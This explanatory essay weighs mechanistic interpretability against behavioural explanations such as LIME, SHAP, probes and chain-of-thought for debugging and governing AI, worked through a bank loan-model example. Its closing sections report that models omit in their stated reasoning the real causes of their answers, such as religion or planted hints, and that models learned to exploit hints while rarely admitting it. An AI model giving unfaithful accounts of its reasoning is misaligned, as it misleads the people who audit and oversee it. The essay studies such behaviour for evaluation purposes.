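# Does interpretability help people debug and govern AI systems more than post hoc behavioural explanations?

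## The two kinds of explanation and the tasks they must serve

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why it produced a particular output. Good explanations are hard to get for neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A network turns an input into an output through a very long series of arithmetic steps, governed by numbers called weights. Training is an automatic process that adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Engineers design the training, but nobody writes the rule that the finished network follows or can work it out just by looking at the weights.

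To find out why a network acted as it did, people can study its behaviour or its internal computation. Studying behaviour means sending the network inputs and reading its outputs, including any reasons it gives. The study of the computation in between is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, observes that many researchers assume that understanding a model's internals makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

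### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects one. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the role of loan officer and had it assess synthetic applications. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and the model approved one and rejected the other. There are at least four ways to explain the rejection.

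A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input, such as the debt-to-income ratio, the credit history or the sentence on religion, by how much it contributed to the output. Some methods (LIME and SHAP are the best known) estimate the scores by altering the input many times and watching the output. Others use the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, on the idea that an input matters if a small change in it produces a large change in the output (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*). Both kinds of method rank the inputs but don't show how the network combines them.

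A *self-explanation* is the reason the model states for its answer. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. In the loan pair, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected one application. When it approved the twin, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a factor in either chain of thought.

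An investigator can also build an explanation from many test inputs. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model propose concepts that might sway the decision, then rewrote each application in two versions, one that brings the concept out and one that removes it. They analysed the pairs in which the decision differed. If the concept has no influence, approvals should flip in one direction about as often as in the other, and McNemar's test, a standard statistical test, gives the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, an imbalance with a probability of about one in a million by chance. Religion appeared as a justification in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. A single flipped pair might be an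 accident of wording, so the explanation relies on the pattern across all 2,500 applications. The method's weakness is that it can only find the influence of concepts that a person or model has proposed.

The fourth explanation is a claim about internal components. For example, a few components halfway through the network might carry the applicant's religion forward to the decision, so that overwriting their values with those from the approved twin turns the rejection into an approval. This kind of overwriting is called *activation patching*. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), a study aimed at the financial services industry, applied it to prompts that describe two borrowers with different credit scores and then ask whether a gender-based fair-lending violation has occurred. One version of the prompt names a man and a woman, and the other names two men. The study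 patched between runs on the two versions, first layer by layer and then one component at a time. Its prompts ask a model to judge a lending decision rather than make one, but the claim takes the same form.

### What people find inside a network

An *activation* is a number that a network computes while it processes an input. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer takes a long list of activations, computes something from it and adds the result back. The list at any layer is therefore the original representation of the input plus everything the earlier layers have added, which lets researchers ask what each component contributed.

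A single position in the list may respond strongly to several unrelated things, so it often does not stand for one concept. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns across many activations that correspond to a concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predicts the presence of the concept, and that changing it affects what the model does with that concept. (In "feature attribution", "feature" means a piece of the input.) A common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. People can label many of these features.

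A *probe* is a simpler instrument. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that someone trains to predict a property from the activations at one layer:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If a probe can predict the applicant's religion from the loan model's activations at some layer, then the information is present at that layer, as we would expect when the application mentions it. But the model may never use the information, and a probe alone cannot show whether it does. To find out, an investigator has to intervene, for instance by deleting the direction that the probe found and checking whether the decision changes. Barez and colleagues point out that a changed decision is evidence that the model uses the information, but an unchanged one may only mean that the network holds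 a second copy elsewhere.

A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, that someone claims work together to carry out a behaviour. In the loan model, one component might pick up the religious affiliation, another might move this information to the end of the application, and a third might shift the balance between "approve" and "reject". This is a more ambitious claim than a probe supports, and it is harder to complete because other circuits may also contribute to the behaviour.

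### Faithfulness and plausibility

A loan officer would probably accept the reasoning about debt and income in the rejected application, but it may not describe what caused the rejection. The literature distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it describes what caused the output, and an explanation can have either without the other.

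Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of the distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the judge acts on it confidently and the decision has legal consequences.

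Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by judging explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether users do better at their work does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So an experiment in which people perform better with an explanation measures how useful it is for that task. That may be just what a developer or an auditor wants, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

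Practice lags behind this argument. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The most common check, reported by 44.1 per cent, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning tests plausibility. 23.5 per cent had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and respondents could pick several answers.

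Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the model's computation, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation and the model diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the sensible question is how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Why the usual labels mislead

Writers on AI governance often contrast "post hoc" explanations with "mechanistic" ones. In a table, *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP as correlational and approximate, and mechanistic methods such as circuits and activation patching as causal and structurally grounded.

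"Post hoc" only means "afterwards". A *post hoc explanation* is any account of a system's output produced after the system was trained or after it acted, and nearly all mechanistic work fits that description too. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify sparse autoencoders, chains of thought and analyses of internal computation as post hoc. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, does the same for analyses of weights and internal representations. The alternative to a post hoc explanation is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules.

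Gradient attributions make the labels even harder to apply. Most authors class them as post hoc methods, along with LIME and SHAP. But computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so an outsider who can only submit loan applications cannot do it. *Pando*, a benchmark for interpretability tools (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), therefore groups gradients with the methods that need internal access.

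Whether a method gives causal or correlational evidence also does not depend on whether it examines the network's internals. Arcuschin and colleagues ran a causal experiment using only inputs and outputs when they changed a sentence and saw the decision flip, whereas a plain probe examines the internals but finds only a correlation.

A more useful way to sort explanations is by the evidence they rest on and the access needed to collect it. *Black-box access* is permission only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *White-box access* is permission to read or change its weights and activations. A *behavioural explanation* uses only inputs and outputs, which include the model's statements about itself. A *mechanistic explanation* is a claim about which internal parts or steps cause an output, backed by interventions on those parts.

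| Explanation of the refusal | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution from altered inputs | Black-box | How the output moves when the input changes |
| Attribution from gradients | White-box | The output's sensitivity to each input, computed through the weights |
| The model's stated reason | Black-box | Text that the model wrote |
| Investigator's account | Black-box | Decisions on many paired applications |
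| Probe result | White-box | A statistical match between activations and a property |
| Claim about components | White-box | Change in the output after an intervention inside the network |

### The claim, and a fair test of it

The strong claim for internal evidence is that audits and certificates need it. Sengupta and colleagues argue that behavioural methods do not examine a model's internal reasoning, and that mechanistic interpretability can give auditors, insurers and regulators verifiable causal evidence. They suggest that a regulator could trace the circuits of a suitably built model and confirm that its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. They also concede that current methods do not scale to the largest models, and they warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts of a model's internals that fail under scrutiny.

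Two of the three authors have since made a narrower argument. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural evidence is enough to put bounds on bias and to show that a capability is present. On that view, the loan model's preference about religion can be established without examining the model's internals, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Behavioural evidence is not enough to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. They believe that claims of absence require internal evidence, but add that the methods are not yet mature enough to provide it on their own.

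Other assessments of readiness are no more favourable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists researchers as the audience for mechanistic interpretability and rates it "Immature; not yet a compliance instrument". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that the field lacks the standard auditing procedures that would make its findings reliable enough for governance. Neither assessment rules out that internal evidence already helps with some specific tasks, which has to be tested by experiment.

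A fair experiment gives two investigators the same question and the same budget, gives only one of them internal evidence, and scores both against a known truth. That truth usually comes from a *planted-behaviour model*, which researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault or rule. Zhong and colleagues, for example, trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule that depends on one to four of ten named fields. The investigator, itself a language model, sees ten inputs with the trained model's decisions and guesses the rule. Another language model applies that guess to 90 further inputs, and the score is the share of decisions it predicts correctly. The investigator then gets the same ten examples again, this time with the output of one interpretability tool. Nothing else changes, so the difference between the two scores measures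 how much the tool helped. The researchers also control whether the trained model explains itself truthfully, falsely or not at all, because otherwise a tool could get credit for information that the model would have given if asked.

Planted rules are tidier than anything a bank's model would learn by itself, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a tool which fails under such easy conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones. Success is weaker evidence, because a tool that works on a planted rule may still fail on a real system. They also count only examples in their budget. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic work also takes computing power and researchers' time and slows iteration, and a bank or a regulator would have to account for these too.

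### Six tasks

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate explanations by their use in specific tasks, and the loan model shows how much the tasks differ.

A developer who notices odd refusals wants to *find the fault*. Often it is a *spurious cue*, an input pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. For example, one branch with many bad debts may have happened to use a particular form layout. An explanation succeeds if it identifies the cue that caused the refusals. To *repair the fault*, the developer must remove the cue's influence without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, and knowing the cause may or may not help much with this.

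An auditor trying to *uncover hidden behaviour* has no odd refusals to start from. The model may apply a rule that its developer does not know about, or one that operates only in circumstances the tests did not reproduce. Someone deciding whether to *approve a release* must judge, by a deadline, how the model will treat applicants it has not yet seen, including what it will not do. Someone *investigating an incident* starts after the harm has occurred, has only the records that were kept, and needs the cause of one particular event more than a general tendency of the model.

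Last, the bank may have to *justify the decision* to the applicant. She needs a reason that is true, that she can understand without training in machine learning, and that she can dispute if the facts behind it are wrong. She would not understand a circuit diagram without that training, even if it were perfectly faithful, and the fluent paragraph about her debt-to-income ratio may not be true. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 44.1 per cent named explaining results to end users as a challenge, and the same share named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

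## Checking a feature attribution

A developer who wants to know which parts of an application led the bank's model to refuse it would probably start with a feature attribution. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 70.6 per cent had used one, and they named 16 techniques between them. An attribution is a list of numbers that depend on which altered inputs the method tried and how it combined the results. The developer therefore needs some way to check the numbers, even though they look like measurements.

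### How LIME and SHAP produce scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model near one input with a much simpler model. For the refused application, it works like this:

1. Split the application into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, and record each piece as present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the pieces left out. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one example.
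3. Run the model on every copy and record its output, here the probability of approval.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Pick a handful of pieces and fit a weighted linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from those pieces alone.

The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

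$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f$ is the loan model, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, and $D$ is its distance from the original application $x$. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Someone has to choose it, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has made clear what aspect of the explanation that choice should control. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that some models are too non-linear for any linear model to fit, even close to the input. They suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the altered copies.

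SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. The payout is the difference between the model's output and its average output. Add the inputs one at a time, and credit each with the change in the output when it arrives. If the inputs interact, the credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

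$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is a subset that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model is given only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a scoring model uses two inputs, a steady income (A) and a clean repayment record (B). A alone adds 10 points to an applicant's score, B alone adds 20, and both together add 50. If we add A first, we credit it with 10 points and B with the other 40. If we add B first, we credit it with 20 and A with 30. The averages are 20 for A and 30 for B, which add up to 50.

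A second, purely additive model awards 20 points for A and 30 for B independently. Its Shapley scores are also 20 and 30. But an applicant who loses her clean repayment record keeps only 10 points under the first model and 20 under the second. The first model awards 20 of its 50 points only for the combination of A and B. The Shapley value splits those points evenly between the two, so the scores don't show the interaction. Equal attributions can therefore hide different behaviour, even when they are calculated exactly.

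With two inputs, the calculation needs the model's output for four subsets. With twenty inputs it needs more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does, but with a different weighting:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$M$ is the number of inputs and $|z'|$ is the number present. The weight is infinite when all inputs or none are present, which forces the scores to add up to the full payout. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting yields the Shapley values. In the two-input example, the best-fitting scores that add up to 50 are again 20 and 30. The fit is exact for the additive model, but for the interacting model it is off by 10 points when either A or B is present alone. A developer who reported the fitting error next to the scores would see that the two models differ, which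 is a good argument for Ribeiro and colleagues' suggestion.

The term $v(S)$ in the formula is harder to compute than it looks because most models cannot process an application with missing fields, so the method has to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee average over the values that a missing field might take given the known ones, but they often simplify by assuming that the inputs are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that Kernel SHAP makes this assumption by default.

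### Randomising the weights

The most basic check is whether an attribution depends on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and computing the attribution again. A saliency map is an attribution for an image that shades each pixel by its score. They randomise all the weights at once, the layers cumulatively one after another, or a single layer with the others left intact. For a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give new scores. If a method's scores barely change when the weights do, they cannot help anyone debug the model.

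A companion test retrains the model on the same data with the labels shuffled, so there is no real pattern to learn, and again compares the maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, to be independent of both the weights and the training data. These methods had scored well on other metrics. A map that only outlined the objects in a photograph would also look sensible to a person, whatever the network had learned.

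Passing the test is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. A perfectly faithful attribution with every sign reversed would still change whenever the weights changed, so it would pass. Failing is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. On tasks designed to control for this, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

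### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

If an attribution ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output more than removing others. In the scoring example, both models rank B first. Removing B lowers the applicant's score by 40 points under the interacting model and 30 under the additive one, while removing A lowers it by 30 and 20 respectively. The ranking is right in both cases, and the deletions also show a difference between the models that the Shapley scores left out.

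Researchers often summarise such tests with two numbers. Let $r$ be the set of top-ranked inputs, $x\setminus r$ the input without them, and $f$ the model's output for the class it originally predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the top-ranked inputs are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those inputs are kept, so lower is better. If $r$ contains only B, the two scoring models compare as follows.

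| | Interacting model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley scores for A and B | 20 and 30 | 20 and 30 |
| Output without B | 10 | 20 |
| Comprehensiveness of B | 40 | 30 |
| Output with B alone | 20 | 30 |
| Sufficiency of B | 30 | 20 |

The two columns have identical attributions but different scores. Both scores therefore depend on the model as well as the explanation, so an evaluator should use them only to compare rankings of the same model's inputs, including a random ranking.

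Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also need to be read together. A third model might award 50 points to anyone who has either a steady income (A) or a clean repayment record (B). For an applicant with both, the Shapley scores are 25 each. Deleting B changes nothing, because A is enough, so B's comprehensiveness is zero. An evaluator who looked only at comprehensiveness would conclude that the model ignores repayment records. But B's sufficiency is also zero, the best possible value, because B alone earns the full 50 points. An evaluator has to delete both inputs to see that the model depends on the pair.

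A deeper problem is that an evaluator can't really delete a field from an application or a patch from a photograph. She has to put something in its place, such as a zero, an average, a grey square or a value from another applicant. If she changes one field without adjusting the others, she may create a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The training data contained no such people, so the network's output for them may be more or less arbitrary. When the output falls, the evaluator doesn't know whether the cause was the missing information or the unrealistic input.

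LIME and SHAP also compute their scores from altered inputs that can be unrealistic. A deletion test that fills gaps in the same way will therefore tend to confirm those scores, including any part that comes from how the model responds to unrealistic inputs. The evaluator could instead choose replacement values that fit the rest of the application. This makes the inputs look natural, but a field that the model never uses can then get a high score because it is correlated with one that the model does use. For instance, a postcode is a clue to income, so revealing the postcode changes the expected output of a model that uses only income.

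Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called Remove and Retrain to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It deletes the top-ranked features from the training data as well, trains a new model, and measures how much worse that model does. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use attributions precisely because they have no access to the underlying model. Also, a drop in accuracy shows that the deleted features carried information the new model could not get elsewhere, but the original model may have relied on something else.

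### Planting the right answer

None of these checks compares the attribution with a known truth. To do that, researchers need a model whose reasons they know. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing both a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape, so a correct map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The methods tested mostly highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

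Of all the checks, this one comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because an attribution that highlights an object the network doesn't use is wrong. It is still coarse, because the researchers know that the network uses the digit but not which strokes, so they can't score the map pixel by pixel. As with Zhong and colleagues' planted rules, success may not carry over to a real loan model. Krishna and colleagues point out that the true importance of each input is unavailable in most real applications.

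### When methods disagree

When the correct attribution is unknown, many people run several methods and hope that they agree. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. One described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy contributed towards or against it.

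To measure how common this is, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. They measured, among other things, the fraction of inputs that two methods' top-$k$ lists have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter versions also require a shared input to have the same rank, or the same rank and sign. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, with $k=11$ words, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on these versions, meaning they put the same word in the same place less than a tenth of the time. The methods agreed more on records of criminal defendants with seven inputs, though 10 of the 15 pairs produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Agreement was generally lower on records of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty inputs.

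The pattern was not the same everywhere. On photographs divided into large segments, the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. At the level of single pixels, the correlation between two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001. (Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input.)

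Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the interacting model, B adds 20 points by itself, removing it subtracts 40, and its average contribution is 30. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and people rarely know which one they need. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had met disagreements at work how they settled them. Half had personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one that is easiest to implement, and another 36 per cent described no way of settling them. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, appears to rest on these two groups, 12 people in all. That is thin evidence about the profession, but it fits Moshkovitz and colleagues' finding that more respondents chose a method for its ease of implementation or documentation (52.9 per cent) than for its rigorous research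 backing (29.4 per cent). A company that is free to choose among conflicting rankings can also pick one that makes it look good.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to remove the conflict between attribution methods by training models so that the methods agree. This might make the attributions easier to use, but trained-in agreement is little evidence that they are faithful, since all the methods could be missing the same interaction.

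### The impossibility theorem

The scoring example is one case in which a Shapley value leaves out something the developer wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such cases exist for almost any question about how a model behaves near a given input. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is *complete*: its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs.
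- The method is *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, and neural networks of moderate size are rich enough. Suppose the user wants to know whether the probability of approval rises or falls as an applicant's income increases slightly. She may use any decision rule she likes, as long as it relies only on the attribution. Call its *sensitivity* the lowest probability, over all the models in which approval falls, that it correctly reports a fall. Call its *specificity* the lowest probability, over all the models in which approval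 rises, that it correctly reports no fall. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So without further assumptions about the model, the user can't conclude that the attribution gives her any information about the direction.

A model whose only input is income shows why. Completeness requires income's score to equal the model's output minus its average output. If the output for an applicant equals the average, income gets a score of zero, whether a higher income would help her, harm her or make no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this idea in their general proof, where they keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it elsewhere to give the score any value they choose.

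This worst-case result covers every model in the class, including ones that no training run would produce, so SHAP might still do well on ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they used each method's attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input, varying more than it did for about 80 per cent of the other inputs tested. They checked these predictions by moving the input up and down by a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because they reflect the model's behaviour near the example, but they were no better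 than guessing on images.

SHAP scores correctly divide up the gap between a given output and the average output, and a defender of SHAP could say they were never meant to answer these questions. People still use them to predict what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but even a score of zero doesn't support that conclusion.

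The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods recover correctly, or to plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, the researchers recommend testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the outputs. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a sensitivity to those inputs more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this guarantee is of little use for a page of text.

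*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a linear attribution can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together. For the interacting model, a developer could report 10 points for A, 20 for B and 20 for the pair, which would be enough to predict what happens when either is missing. With many inputs, though, someone has to decide which groups to score.

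### What an attribution is good for

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the methods and tests conflict because the field built its tools before deciding what they were for. They used a language model to analyse 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77 per cent as proposing a new method, but only 11 per cent as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. It also found that 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but the randomisation, deletion and retraining tests measure different things, and a method can pass one and fail another. These percentages are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88 per cent of a sample of 25. The researchers want papers to define the problem an explanation should solve and to make claims that an experiment could refute. By that standard,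 "B contributed 30 points" is incomplete without a statement of what it predicts.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution would not show how the world produces the outcomes that a model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider researchers who train an accurate model of some phenomenon, explain the model, and then treat the explanation as an account of the phenomenon. They argue that this last step never follows, because a model can predict outcomes accurately without reaching its answers in the way that the world produces those outcomes. If a faithful attribution shows that a loan model relies on the branch where people applied, the bank has learned something about its model, but not that the branch causes bad debts. Oh and Jin apply the same argument to circuits, so it gives no reason to prefer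 a mechanistic explanation. They allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, provided that outside theory or evidence supports it.

The best defence of attributions also treats them as a source of hypotheses. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME ranked "Posting", a word from the message headers, among the most important. A search of the training data found the word in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The attribution didn't need to be exact for this purpose, because once it had identified the word, anyone could count how often it occurred. Madsen and colleagues make a similar case for using post hoc explanations in drug discovery, where laboratory experiments can test the ideas the explanations suggest.

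They also argue that attributions can expose biases no one thought to measure. One investigation of automated hiring found a system that rejected applicants for a clerk's position if they didn't mention floor-buffing. Fairness metrics need a list of attributes, such as gender or age, and nobody would have listed floor-buffing. The paired-application method of Arcuschin and colleagues has the same weakness, and an attribution is an easy way to propose more concepts for it to test. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want to move the field away from post hoc explanation altogether, but in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* they accept that the tools are useful for tasks like debugging. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, about 76 per cent of respondents said explanation methods had helped significantly or moderately, although people who found them useful may have been more willing to answer.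 Testing whether attributions help people find faults requires an experiment.

The bank's developer should treat a high score as a lead and then test it. If the form layout ranks high, she can change the layout on a few hundred applications and see whether the decisions change. Even if the layout scores low, she would have to run the same experiment before telling a regulator that the model doesn't use it.

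## Checking the reasons a model gives for itself

Asking a model for its reasons takes a single question and gets a reply in plain English, whereas a developer may need thousands of altered applications to compute one attribution. The model may give its reasons in a chain of thought or in a justification that someone requests afterwards. A language model produces both by predicting the next words, as it does with any other text, so neither is guaranteed to describe what caused the answer.

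Some researchers check whether a model's explanation of its own answer mentions a cause they know changed that answer. Others check whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's next answer.

### The hint test

Researchers rarely know why a model gave a particular answer, so in the hint test they supply a cause themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
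2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the model's reasoning on those questions mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from an authority figure. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations.

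Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions with four options each. The hint moves 300 answers to the hinted option, and the model mentions the hint in 90 of those cases. The score is 90 out of 300, or 30 per cent.

Some of those 300 answers would have changed anyway, because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The researcher can estimate how many by looking at answers that moved somewhere else. Each question has two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If 100 answers moved to those two options, that is about 50 per option, so chance probably carried about 50 answers to the hinted option too. The hint itself then accounts for 250 changes, and the corrected score is

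$$\frac{90-m}{300-50}$$

where $m$ is the number of chance cases in which the model happened to mention the hint. If it never did, the score rises to 36 per cent. If it mentioned the hint in 15 of the 50 chance cases, the score stays at 30 per cent, and if it did so in all 50, the score falls to 16 per cent. The estimate also assumes that chance favours no option, which is wrong if one of the wrong answers is especially tempting.

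In 2025, Chen and colleagues published the first large result on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Using six kinds of hint, they tested how often the models mentioned the hints that changed their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Training that rewarded the models for correct final answers improved these rates a little and then stopped helping. In another experiment, models learned in training to exploit the hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

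### Scoring the same answers twice

Young extended the test to twelve reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six hints. One hint cited a professor, one claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and another claimed the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a text hint.

Young scored these cases in two ways. One was to search the reasoning for telltale phrases and pass any case without a match to a panel of three language models. By this method, the tested models acknowledged the hint 82.6 per cent of the time. The other was to ask a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer, which gave a rate of 69.7 per cent.

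The phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, even when the model says a professor favours C and then ignores the professor in its argument. The two methods differ most on the professor hint, which the models acknowledged 97.3 per cent of the time by the phrase search and 53.9 per cent by Claude's judgement. The rankings also differ, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve models by the phrase search and seventh by Claude's judgement. Young compared the two methods with each other instead of having people label a sample, so the study can't show which is closer to the truth. It also didn't correct for answers that changed by chance. Young set the models' sampling randomness to zero, which makes such changes rarer, but almost any added text can change a close decision.

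A score on the hint test is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers phrased the hints and what they counted as a mention. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, against 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge counted more responses as mentions, and that the model itself may have changed. Scores also vary with the kind of hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

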